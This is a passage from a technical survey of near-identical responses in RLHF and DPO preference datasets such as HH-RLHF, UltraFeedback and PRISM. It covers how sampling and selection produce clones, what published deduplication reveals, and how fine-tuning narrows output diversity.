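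Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and kept a comparison only if the preference was stronger than the weakest option. This rule probably removed some near-identical pairs by accident, because someone choosing between two near-copies would often select the weakest option. The published pairs may therefore contain less repetition than the crowdworkers saw. The rule also removes pairs of quite different answers that are equally good.

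The final preference model predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. Accuracy alone can't show whether this decline came from more near-copies in the later stages or from better answers, since either would produce it. Bai and colleagues favour the second explanation, because good responses are harder to tell apart and tend to have similar scores.

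### Summaries and rankings

OpenAI's summarisation data had a source of variety that HH-RLHF lacked. For each Reddit post, the pool held summaries from several sources, including the current and initial versions of the model and the original reference summary. The reference came from neither version, so it could add variety even when their summaries were almost the same.

The summaries in this dataset are short, which makes exact copies more likely. Cui and colleagues give an average response length of 37 tokens for this dataset, 95 for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 305 for UltraFeedback. If two draws from one model had a 95% chance of agreeing at each token, given that they had agreed so far, they would be identical 15% of the time at 37 tokens, 0.8% at 95 tokens and about once in six million times at 305 tokens. Real models are not equally certain at every token, and long responses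 can still be near-copies, but exact copies become much rarer as responses get longer.

For InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt. Near-identical responses, or clones, have more influence in rankings than in single comparisons. A ranking of *K* responses converts into *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. If *m* of the responses are clones, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 of the pairs contain two clones, and every other response is paired with a clone *m* times.

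| Responses ranked | Clones among them | Pairs in total | Pairs with two clones | Pairs with one clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 36 | 10 | 20 |

If five of the nine responses to a prompt are near-identical, each of the other four is compared with those five and only three others. Its average win rate then depends mainly on how often it beats one kind of answer. If the pool contains only the two responses that annotators compare, and they are near-identical, the comparison is wasted, but there are no other responses to that prompt for them to outnumber.

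### What a second model adds

Meta and the UltraFeedback team both used more than one model in order to get varied responses. How much this helps depends on how much the models differ. If one model produces the kinds of answer with probabilities *p*ᵢ and the other with probabilities *q*ᵢ, then one draw from each will match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

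The first term on the right is the average match rate when each model answers twice. The second term is the reduction from using two models, which is zero if both produce the kinds of answer in the same proportions. Suppose one model recommends chilling, a fan and a knife 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the other recommends them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The match rate is 46% when either model answers twice and 21% when each answers once.

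Adding a second model reduces near-identical wording more than near-identical advice. Two models that both recommend chilling will probably phrase it differently, so the reduction is larger if the kinds of answer are defined by wording as well as advice.

Meta says it took the two responses from different variants of its model and varied the temperature to maximise diversity. Varying the temperature doesn't always increase diversity. If temperature acted on whole answers, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 for one of two onion answers would raise the match rate from 46% to 53%, and raising it to 2 would lower the rate to 40%.

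According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when it has not seen the kind of response that the latest chat model writes, so Meta considered it important to collect new preferences with the latest versions before each round of training. Models from other companies would probably have given Meta more variety, but the responses most relevant to training a model come from that model, so they are also the most likely to repeat one another.

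### UltraFeedback: four models per prompt

Of these teams, Cui and colleagues made the most deliberate effort to vary their responses, and wrote that they built their pool of models "to avoid the sameness of comparison responses". For each of 63,967 prompts, they drew four different models at random from 17, which gave about 256,000 responses. They also added a randomly chosen principle, such as a guideline about honesty or helpfulness, to the instructions for each response. They wrote one principle by hand for each of four qualities, and GPT-4 wrote ten more for each.

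Many of the 17 models in the pool are related. Ten are from Meta's LLaMA family, three are commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard), and the other four are from elsewhere. With random draws, 84% of prompts would get at least two LLaMA-family models. Some models are also different sizes of the same product, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat, and about 28% of prompts would get two sizes of one product.

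Cui and colleagues deliberately included these related models so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. They wanted to keep a reward model from learning to reward the style itself. This is a good reason to include similar models, but it conflicts with the aim of collecting dissimilar responses.

GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues showed it all four responses together to make the scores more consistent. If two responses are near-copies, a judge that sees them side by side is more likely to give them equal scores.

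At six pairs per prompt, the dataset could supply about 384,000 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, or 11% fewer. Tied scores may explain the difference, since a tie has no winner. Even if they do, the ties wouldn't show that the responses were similar, because GPT-4 may have given equal scores to very different responses.

When Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model, they used the difference in scores as a margin, as Meta had done for Llama 2. The margin requires a larger gap in reward when GPT-4 scored one response far above the other, so near-copies with almost equal scores push the two rewards apart less than a pair with a clear winner does. Developers who keep only the winner and loser of each UltraFeedback pair lose the score differences that set this margin.

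### PRISM: both methods in one conversation

In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, a participant wrote a message and rated answers from up to four of the 21 models. The interface then kept the highest-rated model for the rest of the conversation, and the participant rated two of its answers at each later turn.

Kirk and colleagues count 8,011 conversations and 27,172 turns, so about 19,200 turns, or 71%, came after the first turn of a conversation. Those later turns contain about 56% of all responses. Someone who knows only that the dataset covers 21 models could easily miss that most turns compare responses from the same model.

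Kirk and colleagues report that two answers from the same model were more similar in style and content than answers from different models, and that participants gave them closer ratings. Participants also gave higher ratings in later turns. They had already picked a model they liked by then, so two answers may have received similar ratings simply because both were good.

To avoid identical answers, the researchers tested each model's recommended settings in a pilot and raised the temperature to 1 where the default made two responses too alike. Aleph Alpha's Luminous models and Google's PaLM 2 had a default of 0, at which both answers would have been the same. Other settings still limited variety. The Claude models ran at a temperature of 1 but with a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 5, so they chose from at most five tokens at each position. The researchers also instructed every model to keep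 its answers to about 50 words, which left less room for the answers to differ.

PRISM handles near-copies better than HH-RLHF in one respect. Participants rated each answer separately on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Two near-copies can therefore receive almost the same score, whereas a forced choice would have made one the winner and the other the loser. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study how to personalise models for individual users.

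### The best and worst of five

These datasets date from 2020 to 2024. In a common recipe today, the model being trained writes about five responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model scores them without any person reading them. The developer then trains the model with DPO, using the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, followed this recipe with two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Tülu 3 trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They cite earlier work that found as few as five responses are enough for significant gains. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 to estimate each prompt's difficulty, and presumably used the same temperature for the pairs.

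They took their prompts from UltraFeedback but replaced its responses with new ones. Training data described as based on UltraFeedback may therefore lack the variety that Cui and colleagues built into the original.

Keeping only the best- and worst-scored responses removes many near-identical answers if the scores are accurate, because all the other copies are dropped. At a temperature of 0.8, the approximation for the onion question gives probabilities of 65% for chilling, 28% for a fan and 7% for a knife, so two random responses match 51% of the time. If the reward model gives answers of the same kind the same score and answers of different kinds different scores, the best and worst of five match only when all five are of the same kind, which happens 12% of the time.

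But reward models don't give near-identical answers identical scores. One chilling answer may be slightly longer or more polite than another, so their scores will differ even if annotators would value them almost equally. If the scores of equally good answers are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among *n* answers is as follows.

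| Answers drawn | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 *s* |
| 5 | 2.33 *s* |
| 10 | 3.08 *s* |
| 20 | 3.73 *s* |

With five answers and an *s* of 0.5, the gap is about 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means annotators would choose the better response 76% of the time. So five equally good versions of the same advice produce what looks like a clear preference. Discarding pairs with small gaps would not reliably remove such cases, because the selection picks the pair with the largest gap.

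Noise also causes trouble when the pool is mixed. If the scores of chilling answers vary by more than the average gap between chilling and fan answers, the best and worst responses may both recommend chilling even though a fan answer was available. As the noise grows, the match rate rises from 12% back towards the 51% of a random pair. It could exceed 51% if one kind of answer gets especially erratic scores, because the best and worst responses would then both be of that kind.

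Drawing more responses has two opposite effects. With 20 draws, the chance that all recommend chilling is about 0.02%, so the pool almost always contains an alternative. But the largest gap between clones is also 60% wider than with five draws. Xiao and colleagues tried choosing the preferred response from 20 samples to get more out of difficult prompts, and it didn't improve the trained model. They were not studying clones, so this result doesn't show which effect is stronger.

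In DPO, a response's reward is a sum with one term for each token. If the two responses in a pair are identical, the sums are equal and the model learns nothing from the pair. If they begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, and the comparison depends on the text from the first difference onwards. A pair that differs only in a polite closing sentence trains the model to add or omit that sentence, depending on which version happened to score higher.

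More consistent scoring should reduce this problem, and Cui and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They trained one reward model on detailed scores GPT-4 gave to four responses at once, and another on overall scores it gave to each response separately. On WebGPT, a set of human preferences about answers to questions, the first model correctly predicted 65.2% of choices and the second 62.0%. They suggest inconsistent standards as one possible cause of the gap. However, the detailed scores also covered separate criteria, and the two models performed about equally on the other three test sets.

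### Other ways to select from the pool

Some developers keep or discard responses one at a time. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, had Mistral-7B-Instruct write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. Three copies of a small model scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. If the three scores were close together, Yao and colleagues labelled the response desirable when all were at least 7 and undesirable when all were at most 4. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) passed.

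Yao and colleagues removed duplicate prompts before sampling, but their description of the method doesn't mention doing the same for responses. Their threshold also treats near-copies differently from the best-and-worst rule. Two near-copies of a good answer will usually both pass, and because the training method, KTO, learns from single responses labelled good or bad, the same content counts twice. But so few responses pass that two may rarely come from the same prompt. Yao and colleagues list slightly lower response diversity among the drawbacks of their strict filtering.

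There is also some doubt whether a large gap in scores makes a good training pair. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scores of UltraFeedback's four responses varied for each prompt. They set aside the third of prompts whose scores varied most and divided the rest by average score. They trained Llama-3-8B on each group using two methods, one of which was SimPO, a variant of DPO. They then tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

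| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate with SimPO | AlpacaEval win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Widest spread in scores | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Narrower spread, low average score | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Narrower spread, high average score | 25.2% | 17.7% |
| All prompts | 17.5% | 18.2% |

The high-scoring group did not always have a clear advantage. When Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, all the groups' AlpacaEval results were within one percentage point of each other. They also used UltraFeedback's original responses, which come from several models, so the results might differ if the best and worst answers came from a single model.

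A narrow spread in scores doesn't show that responses are near-identical either. Lee and colleagues describe the high-scoring group as consistently good responses in diverse writing styles. But the scores in these experiments measured how close each response was in meaning to an answer by GPT-4o, so four high-scoring responses can't be very far from one another in meaning. The group may therefore repeat more content than the other groups, even if the wording varies.

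### From a recipe to a count

The same sampling method can produce very different numbers of near-identical answers depending on the prompt. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks with reference answers. If a task has a one-word answer, four unrelated models may all give it, while one model at a temperature of 1 may write four quite different poems.

If a paper doesn't mention duplicates, that is also weak evidence that they stayed in the dataset. The team may have routinely removed identical responses without reporting it, or the interface may have resampled a response that matched the first. Without such a step, the responses may not have been diverse, even if the paper says it aimed for diversity.

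To count near-identical answers, researchers need the responses, a measure of similarity and a cut-off for how similar two answers must be. UltraFeedback keeps all four responses to a prompt, so researchers can check the whole pool. HH-RLHF includes only the pairs on which crowdworkers expressed more than the weakest preference. A developer who publishes only the best and worst of five responses leaves out the other three, which may include near-identical answers.

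## Redundancy measured in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and other released data

No published count of groups of near-identical answers has turned up for HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or any other released preference dataset. The published measurements are narrower. One study compared the two responses in each pair of four datasets and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in the other three. Other researchers looked for repeated prompts or identical text while cleaning training data, and found very few repeated prompts in UltraFeedback.

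### How similar the two responses in a pair are

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback with two other public datasets. LMSYS Arena Preferences contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. PKU-SafeRLHF is about the safety of answers. For each pair, they embedded the chosen and rejected responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model, and calculated the cosine similarity between them. They also tried several other embedding models, and the distances were highly correlated across models.

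HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than the other datasets. This is expected because versions of one model wrote nearly all its responses, while UltraFeedback used four different models for each prompt. More surprisingly, LMSYS had more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, even though its responses come from a much wider range of models than those of the other three datasets. Either different chatbots often give much the same answer, or the embedding model gives two answers a high similarity just because they address the same question.

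Shen and colleagues present the similarities as histograms and don't state what share of pairs lies above any particular value. Their result therefore ranks the datasets but doesn't show how many HH-RLHF pairs are near-copies.

The ranking may also partly reflect length, since HH-RLHF's responses are much shorter than UltraFeedback's and so have less room to differ. Shen and colleagues also removed ties from LMSYS, which probably made it look less repetitive than it was, because near-copies are especially likely to tie. Anthropic had already discarded the HH-RLHF comparisons with the weakest preference before releasing the dataset.

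### Do similar pairs teach a reward model less?

Shen and colleagues called a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity of its responses was below 0.8. They trained reward models on these pairs alone and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The selection often helped their smallest model, with 350 million parameters, predict the evaluation labels, but it made little difference to the models with 1 billion parameters or more.

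They offer two explanations. The embedding model has at most 33 million parameters, so its measure of similarity may be of little use for a reward model with billions. Alternatively, how much the reward model learns from a pair may depend on what it has already learned.

Another, simpler explanation is that the test could only have revealed a small effect. If half the pairs in the random sample were useless near-copies, replacing them would double the amount of useful data, but doubling the data improves a reward model only slightly. Of the four datasets, accuracy rose most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones. If only a fifth of the pairs were useless, replacing them would be equivalent to about a third of a doubling. So even if a large reward model learned almost nothing from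 near-copies, the test would still show little difference.

Any pairs of near-identical answers in the evaluation set limit the effect further, because their labels are nearly random and no choice of training data will help a reward model predict them.

Shen and colleagues also looked at redundancy across whole datasets. With 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, reward models reached more than 95% of the accuracy they achieved with all of it. They needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF to do the same, and the researchers describe that dataset as "not very redundant". But much of this contrast comes from size, because HH-RLHF had about 140,000 examples and PKU-SafeRLHF about 30,000. The fractions therefore correspond to 14,000 to 35,000 examples of HH-RLHF and at least 15,000 of PKU-SafeRLHF. LMSYS is a fairer comparison because it is about as large as PKU-SafeRLHF, and reward models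 needed a smaller fraction of it than of PKU-SafeRLHF. However, extra examples may add little because the prompts are alike or the labels are noisy, so this result isn't specific to near-identical answers.

In another test, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of pairs. Reward models kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and 79% to 93% on HH-RLHF. Random swaps weaken every preference but don't change which response wins more often. If annotators choose one response 75% of the time, the swaps reduce this to 60%. If the responses are nearly identical and annotators choose one 52.5% of the time, the swaps reduce this to 51%.

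As the noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. Many near-copies would make the labels noisier, but so would careless annotators or annotators with different tastes.

### Duplicates found during cleaning

*SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks UltraFeedback Binarized, a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. *InSPO* (2025) describes how its researchers cleaned UltraFeedback for their experiments. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) does the same for Light-R1's preference pairs, which cover reasoning problems with a definite final answer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) introduces a dataset in which experts wrote the preferred response in 91% of pairs.

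| Source | Size before cleaning | What the researchers checked | Prompts or responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 61,135 pairs | Repeated prompt identifiers | Prompts | 11 duplicates |
| He and colleagues | 61,135 pairs | Empty text | Responses | 101 pairs with at least one empty response |
| *InSPO* | About 64,000 pairs | Exact copies of a prompt and its response, plus length, safety and confidence | Both | About 60,000 pairs left |
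| *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* | 3,000 pairs | Repeated questions, and pairs with the same final answer | Both | 1,659 pairs left |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 5,386 pairs (no cleaning step) | Number of distinct texts | Responses | 5,329 distinct rejected responses |

The two UltraFeedback checks suggest that exact repetition across its records is rare. Repeated prompt identifiers affect about 0.02% of the pairs, although this check would miss reworded questions. *InSPO*'s cleaning removed about 6% of pairs in total, so exact copies can't account for more than that.

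Neither check compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so neither shows how often the two are nearly identical. The search for empty text did find 11 identical pairs among the 101 incomplete ones, but only because both responses were empty.

The Light-R1 figure is much higher, at 45% of pairs removed. But it counts both repeated questions and pairs whose final answers match, and two solutions can reach the same answer by completely different methods. The researchers then used a small model to write rejected responses for 5,000 new problems and obtained only 2,475 valid pairs. The small model had presumably solved many of the other problems correctly, so those responses couldn't be used as wrong answers.

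The expert-written dataset has only 57 more pairs than distinct rejected responses, so exact repeats make up about 1% of the rejected responses at most. This count treats two responses that differ by a comma as distinct, so the dataset may still contain near-copies.

Some researchers remove pairs with identical responses. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports this step for several preference datasets, including one from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two suggestions for filling a gap in their code. If the gap needs only a closing bracket or a variable name, two good models may well suggest the same thing.

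*TOUMAII* (2026) applies a looser test to a dataset of tool calls, which are structured requests that a language model sends to other software. In most of the pairs it removed, the rejected response matched the reference answer on every part of the scoring rule. Two such calls can have the same effect even if their text differs. This test comes closer to the idea of approximate clones than a string comparison does, but it needs a scoring rule that can recognise equivalent answers, which most open-ended questions don't have.

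Some deduplication methods leave pairs of near-identical responses in the dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pooled public datasets and removed a record if its conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched those of another record. This prevents the same comparison from counting twice, but it keeps pairs whose two responses are identical and second copies of a comparison that differ by one word.

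Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, removed repeated prompts when they combined five preference datasets. One of the five, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs and includes material from UltraFeedback. For each repeated prompt, they kept the record whose chosen response a reward model scored highest. They justified this by noting that the responses usually differed only in minor ways, mostly in style, and suggested that related models had written them. This is a rare direct observation of similar responses to the same prompt across released datasets, but it is an impression, and they gave no count.

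### Closeness in quality and closeness in text

Researchers sometimes measure how close two responses are in quality and describe the result as closeness in text. These are different properties, because two responses can be equally good without sharing a sentence, and a correct response can be almost identical to a wrong one.

Djuhera and colleagues had a reward model score both responses in every pair. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, most score differences were close to zero, which they attribute to "near-identical completions". But they didn't compare the texts in this analysis, so the responses may simply have been equally good.

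Another of their datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, shows the opposite case. Its creator made the rejected versions by inserting bugs into working programs, so the two programs in a pair are very similar in text but differ greatly in quality. An embedding model could easily place them close together, and a developer who removed pairs above a similarity of 0.8 might discard the examples that teach a model to detect bugs. The reward model agreed with the labels more often here than in the other four datasets, but it may have been responding to the explanatory comments in the correct versions rather than to the bugs.

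In the other four datasets, the reward model agreed with the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest near-identical responses as one possible reason. To explain all the disagreement, near-identical pairs would have to make up 40% to 60% of the data, assuming the reward model guessed on those pairs and agreed with the labels on the rest. Mistakes by the reward model and the original annotators probably cause much of the disagreement. The reward model also isn't fully independent, because UltraFeedback was part of its training data.

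### How reliable labels on close pairs are

If annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, a majority vote among nine of them picks that response 95% of the time. If they prefer it 52.5% of the time, as they might when the two responses are nearly identical, the same reliability takes about 1,080 annotators. In a dataset with one label per pair, the labels for nearly identical responses are therefore close to random.

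Evidence from Llama 2 fits this. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's finding that annotators agree less often when two responses are closer in quality. Meta's reward models were also less accurate when annotators had reported only a slight preference. However, Meta grouped its pairs by strength of preference, not by similarity of text, so a slight preference may mean that the responses were near-copies or that they were different answers of similar quality.

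Labels on close pairs can also be consistently biased. Copilot Arena shows two code suggestions in order, and a programmer may accept the first without properly reading the second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* therefore keeps only cases where the programmer accepted the second. When two suggestions are nearly the same, the programmer has little reason to read past the first, so order probably affects these pairs most.

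Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback sometimes gives the chosen and rejected responses the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) resolved ties by treating the longer response as the better one. Under that rule, the label for two near-copies with equal scores depends entirely on length. With enough such pairs, a reward model would learn to favour longer answers, even though no judge had expressed that preference.

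A common remedy is to discard pairs with similar scores, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) does, but the evidence for it is mixed. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a Chinese preference dataset, discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than a threshold and tried several thresholds on 1,000 prompts. The trained model generally improved as the threshold rose to 2.0 and got worse after that, possibly because a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

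Djuhera and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, in two ways. When they kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in reward, the average benchmark score fell by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 points for a Qwen model. When they instead kept every pair on which the reward model agreed with the label, however small the difference, the scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. This suggests that whether a label identifies the better response matters more than how far apart the responses are.

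Lee and colleagues' study of UltraFeedback also counts against simply discarding close pairs. They got good results from prompts with consistently high-scoring responses, including when they grouped the prompts by GPT-4's original scores. A Llama model trained on the group with high, similar scores had a 16.3% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 5.0% for the group with the widest spread and 17.5% for the full dataset.

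Lee and colleagues also tested how well UltraFeedback's labels matched separate scores for the same responses, and found the best matches mainly in the high-scoring, narrow-spread group. They measured the match by the cosine similarity between the list of labels and the list of scores, which is close to 1 whenever the numbers within each list are positive and similar in size. Close responses would therefore show a good match even if their labels were unreliable. If two responses have labels of 5 and 4 and scores of 0.80 and 0.81, for example, the cosine is 0.99, even though the labels and scores rank the responses in opposite orders.

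### What each release format hides

*RLHF Workflow* lists 115,396 pairs for 115,092 prompts in HH-RLHF. At most 304 prompts can have more than one pair, so the dataset has only two responses for almost every prompt. Researchers can measure how similar those two responses are, but they can't tell whether the model also produced others like them.

UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which allows six pairwise comparisons, but the paired version lacks about 11% of them. If the missing comparisons are ties, they are the ones most likely to contain near-copies.

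Redundancy is harder to see in UltraFeedback Binarized. According to He and colleagues, it uses the best-scoring response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. The table shows how often a set of near-copies among the four responses would be visible in a single released pair. It assumes that near-copies have equal scores, that different answers have different scores, and that each different answer is equally likely to be the best.

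| Pool of four responses | Two responses at random | Best response and a random other | Best and worst responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies and two different answers | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| Two sets of two near-copies | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Three near-copies and one different answer | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Four near-copies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If every pool contained exactly two near-copies, the binarized version would pair them for only one prompt in nine. A version that paired the best and worst responses would never pair them if the scores were exact, but scores are noisy in practice, so some near-copies would still be paired.

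Combined datasets lose further information. TuluDPO draws on more than seven earlier datasets and includes both on-policy and off-policy responses, but according to Djuhera and colleagues it has no details about individual examples. Without those details, researchers can't easily tell whether a pair came from one model or two. Removing repeated prompts, as Djuhera and colleagues did, can lose still more. Two records with the same prompt may contain up to four responses, enough to look for a group of near-identical answers, but only two responses remain after deduplication.

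The released data can be used to count clone sets in UltraFeedback's groups of four responses, which would show how often different models give nearly the same answer to a prompt. Because each model answered a given prompt only once, the count would be of little use for estimating redundancy in HH-RLHF or in newer datasets where one model writes every response.

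## How fine-tuning narrows what a model samples

Fine-tuning usually reduces how many kinds of answer a model produces, which leads to more near-copies when that model writes every response. To show that fine-tuning caused the repetition, researchers have to sample the same model before and after it, because the model may have been just as repetitive before, or the question may have only one good answer.

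### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Robert Kirk and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, to teach Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to reproduce the summaries that accompany Reddit posts. They then trained the resulting model further with RLHF, using OpenAI's summarisation preferences. The models from before and after RLHF each wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts, at a temperature of 1.

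Kirk and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. They subtracted the average cosine similarity between summaries from 1. They also used a classifier to judge whether sentences from two summaries contradicted each other or one followed from the other. On the first two measures, the 16 summaries of a post were much less diverse after RLHF than after SFT alone, but the third showed no meaningful difference.

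The gap in variety between the two models was much smaller when measured across summaries of different posts. So RLHF mostly reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt, and that variety determines how many near-identical answers a candidate pool contains.

Kirk and colleagues found a clear result only for short summaries. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful differences. They suspected that the problem was their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence. They also noted that RLHF-trained models write longer answers, which can distort the comparison. Their diversity tests started from the SFT model, so the results couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

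### Base models against their fine-tuned versions

Later studies compared fine-tuned models with the base model, which has learned only to predict text. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. Three versions came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe with models available after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform. The fine-tuned versions' answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform, and Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time.

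West and Potts also had the models play two games against an opponent that could see the probability of each move and chose the best reply to their most likely one, so a predictable player loses more often. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
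| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. On prompts where every option should be equally likely, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, so two independent calls would match at least 88% of the time. On some prompts the gap in logits exceeded 14, and a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1. Lowering those odds to two to one would take a temperature of about 20, so raising the temperature within the range that model providers allow doesn't help.

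Random numbers and games are extreme cases, because no answer is better than another. Poems are closer to what preference datasets contain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models continue poems, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between continuations of the same poem. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so 71% of the loss occurred during SFT.

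Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the model after every stage of training. All versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions skip SFT and DPO. Each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers compared only the final answers, without the written-out reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, again measured from embeddings.

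| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. For 16 outputs, it runs from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. The score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 1.3.

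The score for distinct word sequences stayed the same or rose. For Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, even though semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the increase may come from the base model repeating phrases within a single story, which lowers its score. But the increase also suggests that fine-tuned models often express the same content in different words, and a search for matching text would miss those near-copies.

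Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, since the base model got 56% of the GSM8K problems right on a single attempt and Think got 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct outputs only. The drop in diversity was still 83% as large on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format, but only 38% as large on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity than others among high-quality outputs.

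Losing the wrong answers helps users but makes preferences harder to collect, because a pair with one wrong answer is easy to label and a pool of correct, similar answers contains more near-ties.

### Why a reward makes the distribution narrower

In the last step of RLHF, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this step:

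$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the new model, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose training moves a little probability from response *b* to response *a*. The expected reward changes in proportion to *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(π/π_ref) for *a* and for *b*. At the optimum no such move improves the total, so these two changes must be equal for every pair of responses. That condition gives the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues use, except that their β is the reciprocal of this one:

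$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A small β magnifies the effect of small differences in reward. If the rewards in the onion question were 0.2 for chilling, 0.1 for a fan and 0 for a knife, annotators would prefer chilling to a knife only 55% of the time.

| Model | Chilling | Fan | Knife | Two responses match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
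| Optimum at β = 1 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 48% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 83% | 15% | 2% | 71% |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% | 88% |

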